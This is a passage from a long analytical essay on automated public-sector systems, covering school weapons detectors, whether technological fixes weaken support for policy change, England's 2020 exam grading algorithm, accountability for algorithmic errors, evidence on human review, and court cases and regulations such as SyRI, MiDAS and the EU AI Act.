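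Detection systems do find guns. In January 2025 a student was arrested after an Evolv scanner led staff to a loaded gun in his backpack. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI system in one school district identified six real firearms. Finding them is a benefit even if none of the students who brought them planned to shoot anyone, because guns also go off by accident or in fights.

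But Evolv has exaggerated what its scanners can do. In 2022 a student at a high school in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through the scanners in his backpack and later attacked a classmate with it. The school went back to ordinary metal detectors. The Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of making misleading claims about how reliably its scanners found weapons. A settlement in November 2024 required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and to let schools cancel their contracts.

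TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a different method, which Hempfield Area High School tried. Sensors near the entrances measured how students and their belongings disturbed Wi-Fi signals, and software looked for patterns that suggested a weapon. The system often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the system was "not near 95%."

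Even 95% would probably have been too low. If that meant wrongly flagging one harmless student in 20, a school of 2,000 would have had 100 false alarms every morning. The district switched the system off and will get its money back. CurvePoint, the system's maker, said the school had only ever been a test site. The trial succeeded in one respect, because the district had a target in mind and gave up the system when it fell short.

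Hempfield still uses ordinary walk-through detectors. In September 2026 it decided to buy more for its five elementary schools, and a federal safety grant covered the full $121,000 cost, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

### Do security measures make schools safer?

Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well commercial AI weapons detectors work in schools or anywhere else. Research on older security measures is thin too. *Securing schools, protecting minds* (Stilwell, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), a University of Michigan review, looked for studies from 2005 to 2025 of ways to stop students bringing weapons to American schools. Only two met its criteria, one on random searches with metal detectors and the other on an anonymous system for reporting threats. Both found limited benefits, and Stilwell and colleagues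 call the evidence weak.

School shootings are so rare that there might be none during a trial in several hundred schools, with or without detectors. Researchers could more easily measure how many students carry weapons, for example with anonymous surveys before and after a school installs scanners. The surveys would also reflect students who leave their guns at home because of the scanners, whom a count of confiscated guns would miss.

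Other research examines how security measures affect students who never bring a weapon. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) reviewed the effects of door locks, metal detectors and security staff on mental health and behaviour, but deliberately did not assess whether they prevent violence. Two of the stronger studies found that students felt less safe in schools with metal detectors, while another study found that students in such schools were less afraid. In Flint, Michigan, where crime is high, many students told interviewers that security measures made them feel safer.

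Most of these studies surveyed students only once, so they can't show whether metal detectors made students afraid or schools installed them because students were already afraid. The results also may not apply to AI cameras, because students can easily forget about software running on cameras that were already there.

Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, rejects the argument that detectors are worth having if they might prevent even one shooting. She told Undark that feeling watched harms students, and that schools lose money they could have spent on something more effective. She may be right about the money, but a district can't know without better evidence on the alternatives. The evidence for the only alternative in the Michigan review, the anonymous reporting system, was also weak.

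### Could a school board decide about guns?

One objection to the idea that detectors replace a decision on guns is that school boards have no power over gun law. They can't avoid a decision they have no authority to make. Many states don't even let cities add their own gun restrictions. A board that thinks its state's gun laws are far too weak still has to protect students, and buying a detector is one of the few things it can do.

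This is a strong objection. Gun detectors also fit poorly with the third of the four conditions for standing in for a decision, that the system embeds one answer to the dispute. A gun detector works the same way under strict gun laws and loose ones, and a school that uses one doesn't commit anyone to either. But the objection applies only to school boards. State legislatures and Congress also pay for school security, and they can change gun law.

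The second objection is that legislators can pay for school security and limit guns at the same time. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which required closer background checks on gun buyers under 21 and provided money for school safety. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature passed a law that raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, let courts take guns from people judged dangerous, and paid for more school security. The security money may have made the gun limits easier to pass by giving reluctant legislators something to support.

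Tennessee is a better example of security money taking the place of a decision on guns. In March 2023 a shooter killed three children and three adults at the Covenant School in Nashville. Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, asked for a law that would let courts temporarily take guns from dangerous people. Legislators approved more than $200 million for school safety, including money for an officer in every public school, and adjourned without voting on his proposal. They passed no new limits on guns in a special session that August.

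But the security money may not be the reason the proposal failed. Many Tennessee legislators opposed any new limit on guns and would probably have let it fail anyway. The study by Luca and colleagues can't show whether the money made a difference, because its data covered gun laws and not spending on school security. The money didn't end the argument either, as protesters kept returning to the state capitol to demand gun limits.

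The evidence that gun detectors stand in for a decision on gun law is weak. They more plausibly stand in for a decision that school officials can make, about how many students may face armed police by mistake for each gun found. Omnilert built its software to flag anything that could be a gun, which treats missing a gun as worse than a false alert. A district that accepts this setting also accepts that judgment, unless its own procedures reliably stop false alerts from reaching the police.

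The false alarm at Kenwood started a public argument about this. Julian Jones, a county councilman, called for a review of the system, and Mark Conway, a councilman in Baltimore City, proposed hearings on AI security in the city's schools. Jones later said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert had helped prevent "bad outcomes", and he and the officials agreed that staff needed retraining every year. When the district announced that agreement, it explained again who should check an alert but did not promise to change how readily the software raises one.

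## Do such fixes make the underlying conflict harder to resolve?

Critics of technological fixes often warn of entrenchment, which can mean either that a fix causes the original problem to persist or get worse, or that it makes the unresolved decision harder to make. Either can happen without the other. Feedback loops in crime prediction, for example, may make policing less fair while people argue about policing more than ever. Spam filters, by contrast, dealt with most of the problem and largely ended the debate.

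Showing whether a fix made a conflict harder to resolve requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Americans disagreed about the police long before anyone sold crime forecasts, so their continued disagreement doesn't show that forecasts are to blame. Critics have suggested five ways a fix could make a conflict harder to resolve. It could relieve public pressure, take money from other remedies, tie an institution to a contract or a set of data, create a lobby for keeping it, or drive out the staff who could do the work some other way. Researchers have tested the first much more thoroughly than the others.

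### Does a fix relieve public pressure?

If a fix relieves pressure to resolve a conflict, people who know about it should support other remedies less than people who don't. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. Their fix was a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Electricity companies would put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The other remedy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, which would cut emissions much more but also cost people money.

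In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

Perhaps people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. To check, Hagmann and colleagues offered some people an unrelated nudge that enrolled employees in a pension plan:

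| Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing what the tax would cost | 46% | 38% |
| Stressing the cost, energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Stressing the cost, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |

Neither repeat produced a statistically significant result on its own, but the energy nudge lowered support every time and the pension nudge didn't. In another experiment, alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy, were 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to support the tax if they considered the nudge first.

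The last experiment tested whether better information would raise support for the tax. Support was 70% among people who considered the tax first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% when people learned how little the nudge would achieve, though they still liked the nudge about as much as before. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well.

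So a modest fix needn't reduce support for a larger remedy if people know how modest the fix is. Most respondents had thought the nudge at least as effective as the tax. Mistaken beliefs can't fully explain the effect, though, because the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax would do more. Hagmann and colleagues suspect that people want to believe in a painless solution, and find this harder when someone tells them the facts just before they choose.

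These were hypothetical choices in short surveys, and nobody knows whether the effect would last. Other research suggests that small and large remedies can reinforce each other. In a Dutch study of meat taxes, Erhard cites evidence that combining nudges with a tax can increase support for the tax.

### Experiments on climate engineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Many people who want to cut emissions worry that even discussing it will weaken support for cuts. The evidence is mixed. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) cites one study in which Americans who read about the idea became less supportive of cutting emissions, and another in which they became more supportive of a carbon tax. A British study found no effect.

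They think differences in method explain some of the disagreement. In some studies, people knew the researchers were interested in climate change and may have answered accordingly. Some studies had no comparison group that read about climate change without geoengineering, and many asked only about hypothetical choices.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to avoid all three weaknesses in an experiment with 2,284 Americans. Everyone read short texts about abortion and gene editing, included to help hide the study's purpose, and a third text about either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. People earned a little money by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to climate charities. The researchers also recorded clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and plans to cut emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no detectable difference,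 and further tests gave evidence against any effect large enough to matter.

Merk and Wagner (2023) ran a Facebook experiment that reached about 340,000 people and measured how many "liked" posts about climate policy or signed up for a newsletter. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference unless the post described it in extreme terms. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* cites a study with a similar result. Support for emissions cuts fell when people read that geoengineering was a "great solution" that left little else to do, but not when they read a neutral description.

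This fits the nudge experiments fairly well. A fix seems most likely to relieve pressure when people believe it is cheap, safe and sufficient. Spraying sulphur into the stratosphere sounds alarming in a way that changing someone's electricity plan does not. In a survey experiment in April 2024, Americans who read a balanced account of sulphur spraying became more worried about global warming.

### Would the same happen with policing or welfare?

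Vendors often present police software and gun detectors as effective and painless, the same conditions under which the nudge lowered support for the carbon tax. But people who oppose a carbon tax may be trying to protect their own money, whereas the taxpayers whose anger a welfare fraud score might relieve are mostly not the people it flags for investigation. The score might make taxpayers less interested in simplifying the benefit rules, but it gives claimants no reason to stop complaining.

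Opinions on policing may also be harder to change. When researchers gave Americans accurate figures on police shootings in their cities in 2021, support for reforms didn't change. However, Ba, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw a website listing community services became less likely to want police sent to nonviolent incidents, whatever party they supported. So learning about an alternative can change what people want from the police, but this alternative was a substantial change in who responds to a call, not a device that left the existing arrangement in place.

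An experiment like the one on carbon taxes could test whether police software relieves pressure for reform. Researchers could tell some people that their department had bought software to reduce bias, tell half of that group how little the software had changed, and then ask everyone whether they support stricter limits on police stops. If support fell after the first message and recovered after the second, that would be good evidence that the software relieves pressure. There seems to be no such experiment yet, for policing or for welfare.

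### Money, contracts, lobbying and staff

To show that a fix takes money from other remedies, someone would have to find a remedy that lost funding because the fix gained it. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related argument about clean energy technology, which some politicians turned to to escape the fight over limiting emissions. The essay predicts that subsidies will start new fights and that lobbying may direct money to companies with no future. Its example of the political trouble is Solyndra, a solar company that defaulted on a $535 million federal loan. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much money other remedies lose. Where a federal grant paid for police software, the grant's designers probably diverted money from other remedies, if anyone did.

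If contracts entrench a system, we should find institutions that want to leave but stay because leaving costs too much. Indiana got out of its welfare contract early but then spent years in court. The Federal Trade Commission had to secure a right for schools to cancel their Evolv contracts, which suggests that some couldn't easily get out. But Los Angeles, Chicago and Austin all dropped police technology without much difficulty. Contracts seem to delay an exit more often than they prevent one. Data may be a longer-lasting problem, because a police department that stops using a forecast still has the arrest records its patrols produced.

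A vendor lobbies for a fix because it wants to keep selling it, while a company that opposes a larger reform may promote a fix to prevent that reform. Chater (2023) describes the latter tactic as a long-standing one, in which corporations promote changes in individual behaviour, hoping that the public and policymakers will treat them as a real alternative to changing the system. Good evidence that lobbying influenced a decision would show that it changed a vote. Most of Chicago's city council wanted to keep ShotSpotter, but they may have been responding to residents who wanted it rather than to lobbying.

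This mechanism could operate even where the public pays no attention. Wagner, who worked on the Facebook experiment, thinks vested interests matter more than public opinion, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024). Public surveys therefore can't rule it out. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* offers a reassuring example from Britain, which in the 2010s both funded geoengineering research and adopted a legal target of net-zero emissions. One country can't settle the question, but the example shows that governments can pursue both.

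An institution that has lost staff would take longer to return to its old method. Indiana had to rebuild part of its local service after moving staff to a contractor. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers when its fraud model failed, so it could go back to them. England's exam regulator had an even easier fallback in 2020, because teachers had already supplied a grade for every pupil. The Indiana and Amsterdam cases suggest that an institution should keep people who can do the work until it knows that the system is good enough, but they don't show how quickly staff lose skills they no longer use.

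### England's exam grading algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19, including A levels, which many 18-year-olds need for a university place. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing if possible, but the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, told it to arrange calculated grades and keep the overall results similar to those of earlier years.

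Schools gave each pupil a "centre assessment grade", the grade teachers thought the pupil would probably have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that teachers were generous. Using their grades would have raised the share of A levels at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, so Ofqual wanted a common standard.

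Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram by one of the exam boards, sets out the method:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils got in that subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than those pupils.
3. Hand out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 biology pupils, about as able as those of earlier years, when 10% got an A, 40% a B and 50% a C. The algorithm will award two As, eight Bs and ten Cs:

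| Rank in class | Teachers' grade | Algorithm's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | A | A |
| 3–5 | A | B |
| 6–10 | B | B |
| 11–14 | B | C |
| 15–20 | C | C |

Seven of the 20 pupils lose a grade. In a class this large, the teachers' grades make no difference and only their ranking of the pupils counts. The third pupil can't get an A, however good she is, unless the class has a strong enough record.

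The method was too unreliable for small groups, so pupils got their teachers' grades if their school had only about five pupils in a subject. For groups of up to about 15, the algorithm gave teachers' grades some weight. This helped pupils in subjects with small classes. About 72% of schools teaching Latin had very small groups, compared with 8% of those teaching psychology. The share of Latin pupils who got an A* was 19 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, while in psychology the difference was 0.2 points.

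### Who lost, and compared with what?

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades, or roughly 281,000, were lower than teachers had proposed. Some 25,000 of these were lower by two grades or more. About 2% of all grades were higher than proposed.

Private schools gained the most compared with 2019. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, against 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools often have small classes, while the colleges tend to have large ones. But Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs that standardising the grades had reduced private schools' advantage, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). He was comparing the results with the teachers' grades, which would have favoured private schools even more. Both claims can be true,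 as with the two sides' figures on COMPAS.

Whether poorer pupils lost more also depended on which grades were compared. The algorithm reduced the share of grades at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for pupils from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.3 points for those from higher ones. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) shows that richer pupils lost more at A and A*.

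Taylor explained to the MPs why so many pupils felt cheated. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them would have a bad day in a normal year and get a B. The algorithm was designed to reproduce that total, so it had to give some of them a B without an exam. All 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade pupils, and those who got a B hadn't done anything wrong. Taylor said the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept this.

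Very able pupils at schools with poor past results had a stronger complaint, because they could get grades well below what they would have earned in an exam. Ofqual had estimated that this affected about 0.2% of pupils, but thought identifying them would take human judgement. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) therefore concluded that appeals after the results were essential. MPs had already warned in July that the appeals system seemed to favour the "well-heeled and sharp-elbowed", as Schools Week reported.

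### Four days in August

Scotland abandoned its adjusted grades on 11 August, two days before the English results. Williamson responded by promising that pupils in England could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual doubted that this could work, because schools ran mock exams in very different ways. Taylor later said the plan would probably have given 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, while leaving out a few who had no suitable mock result.

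After the results came out, pupils protested outside the Department for Education in London. On the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for the mock-exam appeals. Williamson phoned that evening to object, although his office had agreed to the rules, and Ofqual took them down. On Sunday its board decided to abandon the algorithm. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) describes the new policy, announced on Monday 17 August, under which each pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

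The algorithm made the dispute more visible. The government had openly decided to keep overall results steady, but hardly anyone had debated which pupils should get lower grades than their teachers expected to achieve this. Ordinary exam results also reflect the differences between schools, but a pupil can do better than her school's record suggests. The algorithm visibly used that record to help set her grade directly. The episode partly supports Simons's hope that building an algorithm forces hidden disagreements into the open, though most people joined the argument only after it had caused harm.

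The reversal left open the question of how to share out grades fairly without exams, and avoided the hardest part of it by letting results rise. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or above, compared with about 25% in 2019. Taylor acknowledged that the episode had disrupted universities and the following year's candidates. Those candidates would compete for university places after the pupils of 2020, whose protests had succeeded, but they had much less reason to notice what was happening.

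### When does automation quiet a conflict?

The exam algorithm lasted four days after the A-level results, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. One difference is that the pupils all got their grades on the same morning. They knew one another, had parents and teachers who could speak for them, and could compare each grade with the one their teachers had proposed. People with a Robodebt notice usually faced it alone, and had to find old payslips before they could show it was wrong.

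Public sympathy probably mattered too. Few people thought an 18-year-old deserved a lower grade because of her school's past results, while many would readily believe a benefit recipient had been overpaid. The pupils also had a deadline, because universities were about to fill their places. And the government had a simple alternative in their case, whereas stopping Robodebt meant giving up expected savings and refunding money already collected.

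The number of people hurt doesn't always determine whether automation causes a public argument. The false alarm at Kenwood High School affected only four students, but it started a public argument because anyone could understand what had gone wrong. The Border Patrol's stops caused little argument while the programme was secret. Automation therefore seems most likely to quiet a conflict when it hurts people one at a time, its role is hidden, and the public already distrusts the people affected.

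These cases are famous failures, so they exaggerate how often automation inflames a conflict. The systems that best quiet a conflict are the least likely to be reported in newspapers or challenged in court. Researchers could test the pattern by starting from a register of automated systems, noting how each one affects people, and recording which ones provoke protests or get withdrawn.

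## Who answers when the system is wrong?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish a department but can report it to a parliament that can. Bovens doesn't count transparency alone as accountability, because an agency can publish a document that nobody has the job of examining.

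The actor behind an automated decision might be the agency, the company that built the system or the employee who approved the result. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had matched her to the suspect. She could prove she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

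According to *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026), the police admitted to "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, and changed their policies on AI. They didn't explain how the earlier policies had led to the arrest, and they didn't apologise to Lipps. The software's maker said trained officers were supposed to confirm any match independently. Vagle mentions no consequences for the police or the company. A court freed Lipps, but it was ruling on the charges against her, not on how the police had identified her.

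### Why responsibility is hard to place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems in 1996, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited them for machine learning. One barrier, which she called the problem of "many hands", is that so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for the result. Another is that developers treat bugs as unavoidable and so nobody's fault. People also blame the computer itself, as if it could be at fault. Finally, companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for the harm it does.

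Only some of this is specific to computers. Robodebt's averaging was simple enough to explain on one page, but it still took a royal commission to find out which officials had known about the legal problem. Machine learning involves more people, such as those who collected the training data, and makes it harder to say whether a wrong answer is a bug. The software that matched Lipps may have worked as designed, since a program that searches billions of photographs for similar faces will sometimes match the wrong person.

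Automation also changes who makes the decisions that someone should answer for. In 2002 Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers once used their own judgement on each file. Computers then guided them through it, and eventually handled most cases from start to finish. Discretion moved to the legal staff and system designers who turned the law into code and settled each doubtful point once for everybody.

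Appeals usually deal with one person's case, so they don't easily reach those designers. A tribunal can cancel a wrong decision without changing the code that produced it. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member repeatedly ruled that Robodebt's income averaging couldn't establish a debt. Instead of appealing, which would have put the question before a higher court, the department went on averaging other people's incomes.

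When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

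The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sees the same risk in software that drafts police reports. The company Axon relies on busy officers to catch the software's mistakes, which leaves them with the burden if anything goes wrong. An essay on AIhub adds that reviewers constantly correct mistakes that nobody else hears about, and the system gets credit for being reliable. After the false alarm at Kenwood High School, Stewart argued for "accountability from the top" instead of blaming people at the bottom.

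### Is a human reviewer a good safeguard?

Governments usually respond to these worries by requiring a person to check the system's output. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American public-sector policy too, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

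Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some remind officials that they can overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart. He also thinks such policies can do harm, because having a person check a faulty tool makes it seem safe and lets the agency and vendor avoid answering for it.

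*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a later experiment that supports the first part of his argument. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the applicants they chose did well. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and were told that following it could lead them to discriminate.

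The participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Without any AI, they had favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles, but with the biased AI they favoured men. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply approving its recommendations. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

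In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 184 people, mostly students in Switzerland, could adjust predictions of how American pupils had done in a maths test. Their changes made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to change the worst predictions than the better ones. The task was hard because they knew little about American schools and never learned whether they had been right. But a caseworker who sees the same data as the system and seldom hears how a case turned out is in a similar position.

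When reviewers see the system's advice may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with help from what they thought was an AI. Wrong advice affected them most when they saw it before forming their own view. An agency could ask reviewers to record an opinion before seeing the score, but it would then save much less time than it hoped.

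*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal cases and finds little sign that judges rely on them too much. In practice, judges often overrule the scores, which have had modest effects at most. In the first randomised trial, with 1,891 cases in Wisconsin, the court followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but its rates of false positives and false negatives were about the same as when it had no recommendation.

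Whether overruling a score helps depends on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant details such as violence against an adult. Others did worse, partly because they tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. In Virginia, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

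The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could also look at a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of entering foster care. They were free to ignore the score, and they looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions.

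Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that with the score, they didn't have to dig through a family's history and could discuss what had changed instead. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone. Racial gaps seemed to narrow, but only 4% of the children were Black, so this finding is much less certain.

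The Colorado teams knew things the algorithm didn't, understood what went into the score, and discussed each case with colleagues. Most people in the less encouraging experiments worked alone with the same facts as the algorithm. So human review can improve decisions if the agency designs the job well, but it doesn't automatically make anyone answer for them. Families whose cases the Colorado teams decided not to investigate often never learned that someone had reported them, so they couldn't question the decision.

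### What claimants have won in court

People who do find out can sometimes sue. Four well-known cases produced very different results:

| Case | Duration | What the claimants won | Was the policy reopened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | 2013 sentence, 2016 ruling, 2017 refusal by the US Supreme Court | Nothing for Loomis, but written warnings in later cases | No |
| Houston teachers | 2014–2017 | Legal fees, and an end to dismissals based on scores nobody could verify | Only in part, through a settlement |
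| SyRI, the Netherlands | 2018–2020 | An end to the system | Yes, but parliament later allowed more data sharing |
| *Bauserman*, Michigan | 2015–2022 | $20 million, and a right to sue the state for damages | Yes, by the legislature |

Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after pleading guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge had reasons for it besides Loomis's COMPAS risk score. The court told judges not to treat a score as decisive and required written warnings about, among other things, the secrecy of the company's formula and studies that have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. These warnings don't tell a judge how far to discount the score. The court relied on judges to review the scores without evidence that they could do so.

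In the Houston case, the school district used software from the SAS Institute to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. The district announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's, because the software compared teachers with one another.

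The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes a tension between the company's secrecy about its formula and the teachers' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The judge let the due process claim go to trial but rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use, since the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. The district settled that October, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers over "unverifiable" scores (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standard. But the judge had not decided whether teachers should lose their jobs over test results, the question that mattered most to many of them, so a company willing to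 publish its formula could have brought the practice back.

SyRI combined data from many Dutch public bodies to pick out people who might be committing fraud. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Hague District Court announced that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. The court accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but found this system too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, a United Nations expert on poverty, had warned the judges about the threat to the poorest people and later called the ruling a "clear victory".

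This was the broadest of the four rulings because it struck down the law itself. Most of the claimants were organisations, including a national council of benefit clients, so nobody had to wait for a false accusation and then challenge it alone. The government didn't appeal. The court had told the state how much it must disclose, but had no power to settle how suspicious the state should be of people who claim benefits. In 2024, the Dutch parliament passed a law that lets public bodies and private companies pool data to fight crime and fraud, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

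Michigan's system, MiDAS, did the most documented damage. From October 2013 it compared unemployment claims with employers' records to find discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it sometimes relied on averaged earnings. It sent claimants questionnaires through online accounts that many no longer checked, and could then find them guilty of fraud with no employee involved. The state took penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, from wages and tax refunds.

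According to state figures released in 2017, 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer made alone were wrong. Even when an employee played some part, 44% of the 22,589 findings were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the employees helped.

Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late, and Michigan's Supreme Court did not let the case continue until 2019. In July 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

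Michigan's legislature acted sooner than its courts. A law passed in 2016 prohibits the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer detected a discrepancy, and requires an employee to examine the facts. The legislature also reduced the penalties in 2017. The lawsuits, news coverage and a separate federal case probably contributed to these changes. In this case elected politicians did reconsider how harshly the state should treat people it suspects of fraud, but only after the state had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people.

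### Can a law force the decision to come first?

Green wants governments to stop relying on individual reviewers and instead make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could adopt the system only if it won democratic approval. Several governments have adopted parts of this idea, though few require democratic approval.

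Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Lawmakers openly made this decision about a contested kind of policing. But the ban generally doesn't cover software that forecasts where crimes will happen, such as PredPol, and it exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. A police force can therefore sometimes comply by adding a human reviewer, which makes the quality of that review more important.

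For other "high-risk" systems, including many used in welfare and policing, the Act requires record-keeping, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effect on people's rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but after the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the European Parliament and member states agreed to move the date to December 2027. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) see a general softening of AI rules since 2024 in the EU, the United States and China.

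Canada has required federal departments to complete an "algorithmic impact assessment" since 2020. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, and their answers place it in one of four impact levels. At the two highest, a person must make the final decision. Departments are supposed to publish the results. In 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested, when the government had published only 18 assessments. Many of the 303 didn't need one, because they were too old or didn't help decide anyone's case, but the figures show how little of the government's automation the assessments had made public. The officials who want the system also fill in the questionnaire, and no elected body has to approve it.

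US federal guidance from April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies have to test such a system, assess its impact, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using it, though an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Agencies had obtained extensions for 206 uses under the similar 2024 rules that this guidance replaced. The guidance doesn't apply to states, counties or school districts, which run most of the systems that decide who gets benefits or which students the police search.

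Public registers have similar gaps. Mark and Morison cite a Dutch audit that found that only 5% of the AI systems government bodies reported using were listed in the public register. Britain's register also still had few entries years after its launch. A claimant can't ask a parliament or a court about a system that neither institution knows exists.

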